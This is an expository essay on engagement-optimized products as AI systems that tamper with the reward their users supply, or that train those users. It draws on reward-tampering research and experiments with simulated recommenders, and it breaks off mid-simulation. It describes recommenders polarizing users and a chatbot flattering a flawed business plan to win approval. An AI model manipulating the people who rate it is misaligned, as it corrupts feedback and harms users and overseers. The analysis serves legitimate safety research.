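# Engagement-optimized products: the user as a tampered source of reward and the user as a trained learner

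## Two ways to describe a product that maximizes engagement

Engagement-optimized products are feeds, apps and chatbots tuned to increase an engagement metric, which is a measured user behaviour such as clicks, likes, ratings or minutes spent. Social media feeds are the familiar example, and companion chatbots, which people talk to for company, are a newer one. A learning algorithm, a design team running experiments, or both may do the tuning. Here, "the product" means both what appears on the screen and whatever optimizes it.

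Writers on AI risk often cite engagement-optimized products as early, mild examples of a failure they expect from more capable systems, which they call reward tampering or wireheading. Reward tampering is, roughly, an AI system interfering with the process that produces its own reward. Wireheading is obtaining reward by acting directly on the reward mechanism, without the outcome that the reward should track. The comparison mixes two processes. In one, a product influences the person whose clicks or ratings supply its reward. In the other, a product controls the rewards from which a person learns, and so shapes what that person does. Writers confuse the two in large part because the same app can do both at once.

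### A feed that learns from watch time

Short-video feeds such as those on TikTok and YouTube Shorts show one full-screen clip at a time. The viewer swipes to see the next, and the platform records how many seconds they watched. According to *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), these platforms rely on watch time as their primary signal of engagement.

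Suppose a viewer installs the app and spends about twenty minutes a day on it. The feed starts her on a mix of cooking, football, news and a man restoring a rusty knife. She watches the knife to the end and swipes past most of the rest, so the feed shows her more restorations. Two months later she watches seventy minutes a day, opens the app a dozen times between breakfast and bed, and often cannot say afterwards whether she enjoyed it. (The numbers are invented.)

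Both descriptions of those two months use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. The agent picks an action. The environment responds with a new situation, called the state, and a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximize over time. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

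Engineers who build recommenders already use these terms. *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems* (2025) makes the recommender the agent and the users its environment. Recommending an item is the action, the items a user has interacted with so far make up the state, and the user's feedback, for instance a like or a dislike, is the reward. In *RecoMind* (2025), another recommender built this way, an episode lasts until the user leaves the platform, and the agent learns a policy that maximizes the expected value of

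$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Maximizing the discounted sum can favor clips that change the viewer. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and consider three clips in a row. If the feed shows the viewer clips that suit her as she is, she watches 40 seconds of each, and the discounted total is 40 + 36 + 32.4 = 108.4. If it opens with a clip that she watches for only 25 seconds but that leaves her keener on the next two, which she watches for 50 seconds each, the total is 25 + 45 + 40.5 = 110.5. An agent that maximizes the sum will choose the second sequence, while one that counts only the next clip ($\gamma$ = 0) will open with a clip she watches for 40 seconds. Real feeds differ in how much they count later clips, and part of a feed may not count them at all. *Mend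 the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a ranking model for YouTube Shorts that scores one pairing of viewer and clip at a time.

Watch time is also a proxy metric, meaning an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Chang and colleagues, most of them at Google, call the distance between observed behaviour and actual preference the "measurement gap". A viewer may watch for a long time out of enjoyment or passive consumption, and may stop early because she disliked the clip, was quickly satisfied or was looking for something else. Clip length also distorts the measurements. Somebody who watches all of a 30-second clip and a third of a three-minute clip spends twice as long on the second but finishes only a third of it, so watch time and completion rate rank the clips in opposite orders. To correct for these problems,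 Chang and colleagues pool many signals (watch time, likes, dislikes, surveys) and separately estimate the part that clip length, the user's general habits and the session would predict anyway. In live tests on YouTube Shorts, their model raised a primary measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this gap. The observed reward is the number the system receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive if the reward measured success at the intended task, such as serving useful content. The two can differ without any tampering. If the viewer falls asleep with a clip looping, the feed records a high reward even though nothing has interfered with her or with the metric.

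### The feed as the learner

In the first description, the feed is the agent and the viewer is its environment. The feed tries clips, records how long the viewer watches each one, and shifts its policy towards those watched longer. Viewers who understand this can steer the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Train Your TikTok* advises people who want a niche topic in their feed to search for it and follow an account or two; once they watch a video on the topic, the algorithm gradually makes it a regular part of what they see.

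So far this is ordinary learning, since the viewer liked restorations before the feed had any record of it. The description becomes more troubling when the feed's choices change the viewer in ways that make her watch for longer. Two months of restorations may have given her a taste for slow clips that hold her attention longer, or a steady run of mildly upsetting news may have left her in a mood in which she keeps watching. The feed's only reward is the seconds of attention she gives it, so in changing her it has changed the source of its reward. We can call this the tampered-source reading, in which the product increases its reward by influencing the person who supplies it.

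### The viewer as the learner

Nothing in the vocabulary restricts agents to software. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and lists humans, corporations and thermostats among the things the concept covers. (An agent in this sense need not act on anyone's behalf.)

The same two months can therefore also be described with the viewer as the agent and the feed as part of her environment. Her state is something like "on the train, bored, phone in hand". Her actions are to open the app, swipe, keep watching or close it. Her reward is internal, such as amusement, novelty or relief from boredom. Her policy is her tendency to do one thing rather than another in a given state, and it has changed. She now reaches for the phone in moments when she used to look out of the window,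 because reaching for it has been rewarded often enough. The feed determines which of her swipes are rewarded. In this trained-learner reading, the product shapes a person's behaviour by controlling the rewards that the person learns from.

Watch time only explains why the feed sets the user's rewards as it does. It plays no part in her learning. She is not trying to maximize it and may never see the figure.

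*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* also describes a change in the viewer, but uses tools from economics. Its model gives each person an "addictive stock" that accumulates with past viewing, and a larger stock makes the next unit of viewing more satisfying. Economists call this effect reinforcement. It differs from reinforcement learning because the model does not require anyone to learn which actions bring reward.

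### The two loops side by side

*Wit, Wisdom, and Principles of Psychology* describes a cartoon that two undergraduates drew for the *Jester*, Columbia University's humour magazine. Two rats are in a laboratory chamber with a lever and a food tray, and one boasts to the other that it has conditioned the experimenter to drop in a pellet every time it presses the bar. The rat is right that its presses bring pellets, but the pellets also lead it to keep pressing, so an observer can begin a description of the exchange with either one.

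| | Tampered-source reading | Trained-learner reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | The feed: its algorithm, its design team or both | The viewer |
| What the learner does | Chooses the next clip | Opens the app, swipes, keeps watching, closes it |
| Whose reward is at stake | The feed's: recorded watch time | The viewer's: amusement, novelty, relief |
| Who influences that reward | The feed, by changing the viewer who supplies it | The feed, by determining which of her actions pay off |
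| Who is harmed | The viewer, if the change is bad for her, and anyone who relied on watch time to track something else | The viewer, if her new habits serve her badly; the company may lose nothing |

In both columns, the feed influences the viewer, and the viewer can end up worse off. Someone who looks only at those two rows will think the columns describe the same process.

Yet either process can run without the other. A slot machine with fixed odds trains its players but does not adapt to them. A feed could raise its watch time by shifting a viewer's political opinions or making her anxious, without teaching her anything through reward. The processes can also be nested. If the feed's policy moves towards clip sequences that build a habit, because habitual viewers watch for longer, the feed raises its own reward by training the viewer. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation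 in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives a reason to expect some nesting: people's preferences grow partly out of their past behaviour, so whatever changes behaviour tends to change preferences too.

### How the two readings blur in print

Both readings can be drawn from Everitt and colleagues' paper. The introduction mentions a hypothesis, credited to Russell, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If that is true, they write, and if the intended task is to serve useful content, then present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward process. Here the human is part of the process that produces the algorithm's reward. The paper's later examples of wireheading include experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, so the rat is the agent. Everitt and colleagues also remark that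 people build virtual reality devices partly to "fool" their own reward functions, and in that example humans are the agents.

The examples illustrate different points in a general theory about agents of any kind, so none of this is a mistake. But applying them to the viewer and her feed causes a problem, because she resembles both the source of "likes" in the introduction and the rat, which have different roles.

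Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) contains the best-known statement of the tampered-source reading. Russell writes that content-selection algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the algorithm presents. They do this by changing users' preferences so that users become more predictable, and people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. The algorithm is clearly the learner in this account, and it learns to modify "the user's mind" in order "to maximize its own reward". The passage does not specify how the modification happens, but one possibility is that the algorithm rewards people for clicking. Within ten pages, Russell discusses the brain's reward system, which he likens to reinforcement learning. His examples of its failures include drugs, sugary drinks, and eighteen hours a day of video games,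 and he says that a person with electrical access to the system would probably self-stimulate until death. He does not connect these cases to the social media passage, though a reader easily could.

Online discussions of chatbots that flatter their users or play along with their delusions include the remark that such systems are "kind of reward hacking their users", which can be read in two ways. Reward hacking ordinarily means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was for. In this sense, a chatbot trained on approval might win its users' approval without doing what that approval was meant to reward. The phrase might also mean that the chatbot hacks the users' own reward systems, as people say of slot machines.

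The European Commission has described TikTok both as training its users and as adapting to them. In February 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) described users as trained learners, objecting that TikTok keeps "rewarding" them with new content, which fuels the urge to scroll and shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". TikTok has said that it will contest this preliminary finding, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label Addictive Design a Systemic Risk*. In November, a second preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), described how the feed adapts to users and creates "rabbit holes" because the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends. This finding does not treat the user as a tampered source of reward, because the Commission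 does not allege that the feed changes users in order to raise its own reward.

### What depends on the difference

The two readings require different evidence. To support the tampered-source reading, a researcher has to link the product's choices to a change in the person, and that change to a higher observed reward. Studies of what people learn can support the trained-learner reading. For example, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found signs of persistent "wanting" after a month of extensive AI use that brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. That finding would hold even if the AI had learned nothing from the users.

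Remedies divide in a similar way. Chang and colleagues change what the feed's score responds to. That narrows the measurement gap, but a feed that tracks enjoyment more closely may still reward the viewer for reaching for her phone whenever she is idle, perhaps more dependably than before. The European Commission proposed in February that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, and adapt its recommender. A break interrupts the viewer's routine but doesn't change the feed's objective.

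The two descriptions also support different conclusions. Someone who predicts that advanced AI systems will manipulate the people who grade them can cite social media as a precedent only if the product was the learner and the person was the source of its reward. The argument that people are easy to capture with well-timed rewards requires the person to be the learner, and a product with no learning algorithm could serve as an example. The increase in the viewer's use from twenty minutes a day to seventy is compatible with both arguments and does not, on its own, favour either.

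## How a system can tamper with a reward that a person supplies

Everitt and colleagues give the most detailed formal account of reward tampering, writing mainly about agents that interfere with computers and sensors. Their account also applies to agents that interfere with people, such as a feed that changes the viewer whose watch time supplies its reward. But researchers disagree about whether it covers a very common case, in which a system designed only to collect clicks changes its users so that they click more.

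### Observed and intended reward

Textbook reinforcement learning treats the reward as a number that comes from outside the agent and that the agent cannot change. In a deployed system, something physical must produce that number, such as a program on a server, a sensor or a person pressing a button, and it is part of the world the agent acts on.

To model this, Everitt and colleagues give the reward function parameters that can change. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the parameters in force at that time, for example the number of points that each kind of object earns. The observed reward is

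$$R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

Let $\Theta_*$ be the parameters that would reward the intended task. The intended reward is then

$$R(S_t; \Theta_*)$$

The two agree only if the reward function in use matches the intended one, at least in the states that the agent reaches, and receives accurate information. A reward function seldom has access to the state itself. It usually works from an observation $O_t$, such as a camera image, so the observed reward is $R(O_t; \Theta_t)$. The designers assume that the observation is stably related to the task-relevant features of the state. Some variation is harmless (the image changes whenever a robot turns its head), but the relation has to stay within the range that the designers had in mind.

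Either condition can fail through bad design alone. Everitt and colleagues call it reward gaming when an agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without changing it. In reward tampering, the agent's own actions make one of the conditions fail. Changing $\Theta_t$ is reward function tampering. The agent alters the objective until the world satisfies it, rather than earning reward in the ordinary way by changing the world. Leaving the function alone and changing the relation between the state and the observation is input tampering. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

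Many systems learn their reward function from human feedback and keep updating it, so an agent can also change $\Theta_t$ by influencing the feedback. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering. An agent might prevent the user from giving feedback while it keeps exploiting a flaw in the current reward function, or it might manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises its reward without benefiting the user.

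A change in $\Theta_t$ does not by itself establish tampering, because the parameters also change when a user notices a flaw and corrects the reward function, which is what the designers want. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from correction and from accident by asking what initiated the change and whom it benefits. The physics of the system does not determine the answers. Somebody has to specify which influences on the reward are legitimate, and most of the trouble with clicks comes from that requirement.

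### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theory with a gridworld, a small simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, so the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks in it.

They then put the scoring rule on the board as well. One square holds a parameter for diamonds and another holds a parameter for rocks, and the reward becomes

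$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Whenever the agent stands on one of these squares, the parameter flips between +1 and −1. The starting values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, reflect what the user wants.

Suppose the board holds one diamond and three rocks, and the goal area fits all of them. If an agent pushes in the diamond and stops, its observed and intended rewards are both 1 per step. If it first steps on the rock square and then pushes in everything, its observed reward is 1 + 3 = 4 per step, but its intended reward, scored with the starting values, is 1 − 3 = −2 per step. The detour takes time, so it might not raise the total observed reward in a very short episode, but it raises it substantially in a long one.

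A standard learning agent finds this strategy. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment with a version of the board in which the rules appear as words that the agent can push around, a mechanic from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The standard agent quickly learned to rewrite the rule. It then collected more reward than an agent they had designed to ignore that option, but did far worse at collecting diamonds.

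Another variant shows input tampering. The agent sees only the four squares up and to its right, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a particular square, the agent adds a fake diamond to its view, as though it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The best strategy is to cover all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and then go and look at the goal area. The scoring rule is still the one the user wanted, but it now counts fake diamonds.

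Suppose instead that the designers had set the rock parameter to +1 by mistake. The agent would fill the goal area with rocks and collect its 4 points per step without tampering with anything. The final board and the rewards would be the same as after tampering with the rule, so an observer needs to know how the parameter got its value to tell gaming from tampering.

### The directed-path rule

Everitt and colleagues represent these situations with causal influence diagrams, which show variables as shapes connected by arrows. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are all other variables. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one variable affects another. An arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides.

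In the gridworld, two kinds of route lead from the agent's first action, $A_1$, to its next reward, $R_2$:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

On the left, the agent moves objects and the reward function scores the result, as the designers intended. On the right, the agent changes the reward function.

The diagrams are useful because of a rule that Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* for diagrams with a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy. Influencing a variable $X$ can be an instrumental goal (a means to getting reward) only if $X$ lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) from the decision to a reward. Otherwise, the agent either cannot affect $X$ or gains no reward by affecting it.

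Their formal definition uses a counterfactual. Let $U$ be the agent's total reward and $d$ some decision it could have made. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the agent would get if everything stayed as it was except that $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for some $d$ and under every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

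given what the agent knew when it decided.

Suppose a feed can show a reader either a calm post or an angry post about the same event, and it earns a point if she "likes" what she sees. In a calm mood, she would like the calm post 30% of the time and the angry post 25% of the time. But the angry post makes her angry, and in that mood she likes it 40% of the time, so a feed that maximizes likes will show the angry post. If she saw the angry post but was in the mood that the calm post would have left her in, the expected reward would fall from 0.40 to 0.25. The feed therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her mood. If posts had no effect on her mood, the feed would show the calm post.

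The definition excludes side effects. If the angry post also reliably spoiled the reader's dinner, but this didn't affect her likes, the feed would still have no incentive to spoil it.

Suppose a feed asks a new viewer to pick her favourite topics, and her answers affect its reward only by informing which clips it then chooses. Under the analysis in Everitt and colleagues' work on tampering, the feed can gain from influencing her answers only if that makes them more informative, so it has no incentive to distort them. If a rating counts directly as reward, however, the feed may gain by distorting it.

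The rule is much better at ruling out an incentive than at confirming one. If no directed path passes through $X$, the incentive is absent whatever numbers fill in the diagram. If a path exists, some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the real numbers may not. Everitt and colleagues also note in *Agent Incentives* that the diagrams cannot compare the strengths of different incentives.

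### When the reward passes through a person

In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the diagrams to systems that learn from human feedback. The path runs from the system's behaviour, such as a summary or a recommended post, through the person's beliefs, mood or preferences to the like or rating. The first link is hard to remove because people have to see something before they can evaluate it. A post can change a reader's mood before she presses "like", so the incentive exists even when the system interacts with her only once.

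*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) splits the path for a content recommender into the same two links. The content has to influence the user's opinions, and the changed opinions have to influence what the system maximizes. It also warns about proxies. Suppose a designer removes a feed's incentive to change a viewer's political opinions, but the feed still has an incentive to make her anxious. If anxious people drift towards particular opinions, the feed may choose much the same posts as before.

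In the gridworld, the intended route and the tampering route pass through different objects, so a designer could in principle block access to the parameter squares. When a person supplies the reward, both routes pass through that person. For example, a good summary and a misleading one both earn their ratings by changing what the person believes.

It helps to divide the person in two. Let $B_t$ be what she believes about the system's work and $\Theta_t$ the standards she applies to it, so that her rating is

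$$R(B_t; \Theta_t)$$

This makes her both the sensor and the scoring rule, so a system can tamper with her in either role. Ward and colleagues mention a summary that sounds credible but leaves out key points. This is input tampering, because the rater's standards may be excellent, but she applies them to a false belief about the summary, much as the reward function in the gridworld counted taped-on diamonds. A chatbot that puts her in a generous mood, so that she gives four stars to an answer she would otherwise have given two, has temporarily changed her standards, which is closer to stepping on the rock square.

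The division is less clear in a person than in a program. Flattery can make a rater both more lenient and more inclined to believe that the answer is right, and a researcher who sees only the star ratings will struggle to separate the two effects. Not every change in a rater's beliefs or standards is objectionable. An answer that teaches her to spot a common statistical mistake will improve how she rates later answers. The designers presumably welcome this, as they would welcome a user who corrects the reward function.

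A diagram can also hide influence on a person. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks she actually makes. The diagram then has no directed path from the recommender's posts through her changed opinions to its reward. The proposal requires that the model predict the clicks of the original user, uninfluenced by earlier posts.

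*Discovering Agents* (2022) shows how easily a designer could miss that condition. Companies commonly train user models on past clicks, which people made after earlier posts had already affected them. If people reacted to posts differently, the company would collect different data and train a different model, and the recommender would behave differently. The recommender's policy is therefore adapted to how posts change people, but the diagram has no path that would reveal this, and the same diagram also fits a system that meets the condition. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the path rule is reliable only when nothing in the diagram other than the agent's decisions depends on how another part of the system works. A reward based on a model fitted to human behaviour breaks that requirement.

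### Is a click-maximizer tampering with its reward?

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions in order to maximize long-term engagement. They argue that it is a mistake to classify this as reward tampering, though they grant that the classification is intuitive, since the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward.

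In their model, the state records how the user has responded to recent recommendations. A fixed reward function turns those responses into numbers, for example one point per click. The user is part of the environment, and her interests affect the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action.

Kasirzadeh and Evans introduce the user's interests with a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. The platform recommended the same three articles on student politics to both, and both clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for the two students, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A model of the situation therefore needs a hidden variable for what each user cares about.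 Kasirzadeh and Evans call it $\theta^T$, where $T$ stands for transition.

Recommendations can change a user's interests, so their diagram includes paths of this form:

$$\text{recommendation} \to \theta^T \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{reward}$$

By the directed-path rule, influencing the user's interests can be an instrumental goal. In a simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a learning algorithm did pick up a policy of polarizing its users. But nothing on this path alters the reward function, since a click earns one point both before and after the user changes. The change is in how the environment responds to the recommender's actions, so Kasirzadeh and Evans classify the behaviour as transition tampering.

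They add that $\theta^T$ also differs from the intended parameters, $\Theta_*$, in another way. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's actions don't change $\Theta_*$, which is why it can serve as a standard for judging the observed reward. Recommendations change a user's interests, so those interests don't provide a fixed standard. The disagreement matters in practice because several proposed defences against reward tampering rely on assumptions that a recommender violates.

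Everitt and colleagues are more permissive. They allow that a feed's influence on its users can be reward tampering if the feed's task is to serve useful content. They add that the classification depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function.

That remark is arithmetically correct. Suppose a viewer used to click on 30% of the restoration clips that a feed offered her and, after the feed has spent two months carefully selecting clips, she clicks on 50%. Kasirzadeh and Evans would treat the click as part of the state. The reward function still gives one point per click, but the transition function has changed, so a clip now leads to a click half the time. One could equally treat the clip as the outcome and the viewer as the function that scores it. Her average score for a clip has then risen from 0.3 points to 0.5, so the reward function has changed. Any policy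 earns the same expected reward under either description, so no record of what the feed did or earned could show that one description was right and the other wrong.

*Discovering Agents* makes a similar point about influence diagrams in general. Whether a variable counts as a decision, a utility or neither depends on which other variables the diagram includes. If a system maximizes revenue but the diagram stops at clicks, the paper's method for identifying utilities will label clicks as the utility. If the diagram also includes revenue, clicks will appear as a means of obtaining it.

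An appendix by Kasirzadeh and Evans brings the two positions closer than their main text suggests. It considers a recommender whose reward also depends on dwell time, the time a user spends on an article after clicking. The model now needs a second hidden variable, which affects how the user visibly responds to an article, and recommendations can change that variable too. This has the same mathematical form as the camera in the gridworld. In both cases, the reward function receives an observation of what happened, and the agent can alter how that observation relates to what happened. Doing so was input tampering in the gridworld because the camera was supposed to show where the diamonds were. For the recommender, the answer depends on whether dwell time was supposed to show anything.

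That suggests a way to settle the dispute case by case. Tampering with a reward requires a gap between observed and intended reward, and influencing a person can create that gap only if the designers wanted her response as evidence of something else. Her response can then be false, and a system that makes it false to raise its reward has tampered with that reward. If the designers wanted the response for its own sake, getting more of it by changing her is transition tampering instead.

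### A click bought as a click

The owners of a hypothetical website earn ten cents whenever a visitor clicks a link, and that money is all they want. They reward their recommender for clicks, and it learns to make visitors restless because restless people click more.

The observed reward and the intended reward are both the number of clicks. A click from a restless visitor counts like any other, so the two rewards remain the same, and Kasirzadeh and Evans are right about this system. The system may still treat its visitors very badly. Its owners' objective never included the visitors' welfare, and a recommender can faithfully serve that objective by manipulating them.

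Tampering is still possible here, but it would have to happen after the user clicks, for example in the server's log of clicks. If the recommender found an item that made the log count each click twice, the observed reward would rise above the intended reward, and the owners would eventually discover that the extra clicks brought in no money.

The company that pays the ten cents, however, probably does so because it takes a click as evidence that somebody might buy its shoes. Clicks from people whom the recommender has made restless overstate the demand for shoes. If the company trained a recommender on clicks as evidence of interest, the same influence on visitors would count as reward tampering. The YouTube Shorts team described earlier likewise treats watch time as evidence of enjoyment.

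Classification therefore requires naming the people whose task it is, but it isn't arbitrary, because a company's contracts, design documents and pre-launch tests give evidence of what a metric was for. They can also show that the company publicly calls clicks a measure of satisfaction but treats them internally as income.

### A thumbs-up meant as a judgement

Many chatbots have a thumbs-up button beneath each answer. Suppose a chatbot's company uses these clicks to learn which answers are good. A user asks whether her business plan is sound. The plan has a fatal flaw, but the chatbot praises it, and she presses the button.

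This time the observed reward is high and the intended reward is low. If she believed the praise, the chatbot influenced the input to her judgement. If she half suspected a problem but pressed the button because the answer made her feel good, it influenced the standards she applied. Everitt and colleagues' classification fits either way. If the chatbot learns to praise bad plans because praise brings approval, it raises its reward by making the approval less accurate.

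Research on learning from human trainers supports treating such feedback as a report. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews methods in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. An early method, TAMER, predicts the person's approval and chooses the actions that should bring the most of it. Later researchers argued that this misreads people's feedback, which is better understood as information about the agent's policy. Feedback also depends on what the agent usually does, so a trainer may praise a beginner for a move that would earn an expert no praise. Another method, COACH, therefore interprets feedback as an advantage, a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

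The same button press can have different meanings under these methods. Interpreting it as information makes clear that it can mislead a system, but does not prevent it from doing so.

This case is hardest when the user's preferences change slowly. After a year with the chatbot, she may come to prefer flattering answers. She understands what they contain, and her thumbs-up accurately reflects what she now likes. The observed reward then matches the intended one if the company wanted to know what she likes, but not if it wanted to know which answers are good, however sincere she is. A company that says it wants to "satisfy users" could mean either.

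Kasirzadeh and Evans's point about fixed standards matters here, because feedback tampering needs some $\Theta_*$ that stays the same while the user changes, and "whatever she prefers at the moment" does not. A designer could use the standards she held before she met the chatbot, or those she would endorse if she knew how it had affected her. Under the earlier standards, tastes she developed on her own over the year would all count as errors, and the informed standards are hard to measure. Unless the designer chooses a fixed standard, calling the chatbot's influence reward tampering has no definite meaning, even if the influence is bad for her.

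### A paid annotator's rating

A company that trains a language model often pays annotators to compare pairs of answers by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Of all the signals considered here, these comparisons are the most clearly meant to measure how well an answer meets such criteria rather than how much the person enjoys it. An answer that wins by fooling or charming the annotator is therefore a clear case of tampering with a reward that a person supplies.

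It is also a case in which the damage spreads. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company uses the annotators' choices to train a reward model, a separate program that scores answers. Training adjusts the scores $r$ so that the formula

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

gives a high probability to the choices that annotators made. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer they chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward model then scores a great many answers that no annotator ever sees. If an annotator's choices favour confident nonsense, the preference for confident nonsense enters $\Theta_t$ and stays there until somebody retrains the model. This is feedback tampering in the strict sense.

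A reward model can also go wrong even when the annotators' judgements are accurate. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to include the word "AI" and its worse answers tended not to. Another model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human annotators. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because the better answers tended to contain "AI", only the winning answer contained the word in 41.21% of the comparisons, and only the losing answer did in 0.12%. Human raters who followed the same procedure produced a similar imbalance, 36.05% against 1.31%.

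The comparisons used to train the reward model did not show why an answer had won. On new pairs with similar content, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time, roughly the reverse of the judge's preference. When Hahm and colleagues trained the language model further on this feedback, the share of its answers containing the word rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%. Other biases, including promotion of particular brands and sexist propaganda, also increased when they used the reward model to pick the best of several answers.

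They call this alignment tampering because the model in training generates the answers that people compare, and so influences the data used to train it. The observed reward did differ from the intended one, because $\Theta_t$ came to favor "AI", which nobody wanted. But the tampered-source reading doesn't fit this case, because nothing misled the annotators or changed their standards, and each label could correctly identify the better answer. The error arose when the reward model generalized from those labels.

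Part of the effect occurred even without a faulty reward. Hahm and colleagues also selected answers with outside reward models that had no bias towards the word, and its frequency still rose as they selected from more answers, because the best answers tended to contain it. When they broke the link between the word and quality, the increase disappeared. The researchers had deliberately built that link into the model, so the experiment shows that the training method is vulnerable, but not how often models exploit this vulnerability without such help.

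## Experiments in which AI systems learned to influence their users

Outsiders can rarely observe whether a deployed product changes its users, or whether such a change raises the product's reward, so most experiments use simulated users whose tastes and reactions the researchers write. The newer tests on real people come from companies that train chatbots and coding assistants on their customers' reactions. These tests provide quite clear evidence that such training can raise ratings, but much weaker evidence that it changes the customers who give them.

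### Recommenders with simulated readers

A news recommender whose designers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its readership so that clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied the second possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The recommender can change what readers are interested in, or it can drive away the unpredictable ones, which raises accuracy without changing any individual reader.

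Designers can try to prevent this by making the recommender short-sighted, like the feed in the earlier example that counted only the next clip. Krueger and colleagues tested this safeguard in a small game in which cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by half a point but raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that learns only from its current reward should never cooperate, and their simplest agents almost never did.

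The researchers then added population-based training, a method that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but one that had cooperated on the previous step was collecting its extra point when the method compared scores, so the method tended to copy cooperators. Something similar could happen if a company ran several versions of a feed for a month and kept the one with the most watch time, although the experiment did not test this.

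Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with several types of reader. Whenever readers of one type saw an article at the top of the page, their interest in its topic rose, and their loyalty to the site rose or fell depending on how much the article interested them. Over 20 runs, recommenders under population-based training became accurate sooner than ordinary ones. Their readers' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. This extra change appeared only at accuracies above 60%. Rotating the recommenders among separate copies of the site, so that none stayed to benefit from the readers it had changed, did not solve the problem, although the same method worked well in the small game.

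Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the change in readers into the simulation. The experiment therefore shows only that a different training method can make a recommender exploit such an effect more, not that articles change real readers. The simulated readers also did not learn from reward. Their interest in a topic rose by a fixed rule whenever they saw an article about it, whether or not they enjoyed the article.

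Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much total reward will follow each possible action and favours the action with the highest estimate. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a point per click. One of the five users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Another, the centrist, starts at 40% for centrist articles and 20% for each of the others.

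Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor $p$, which averages more than 1. Her chance is capped at 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. The centrist's chances of clicking stay the same whatever the recommender shows.

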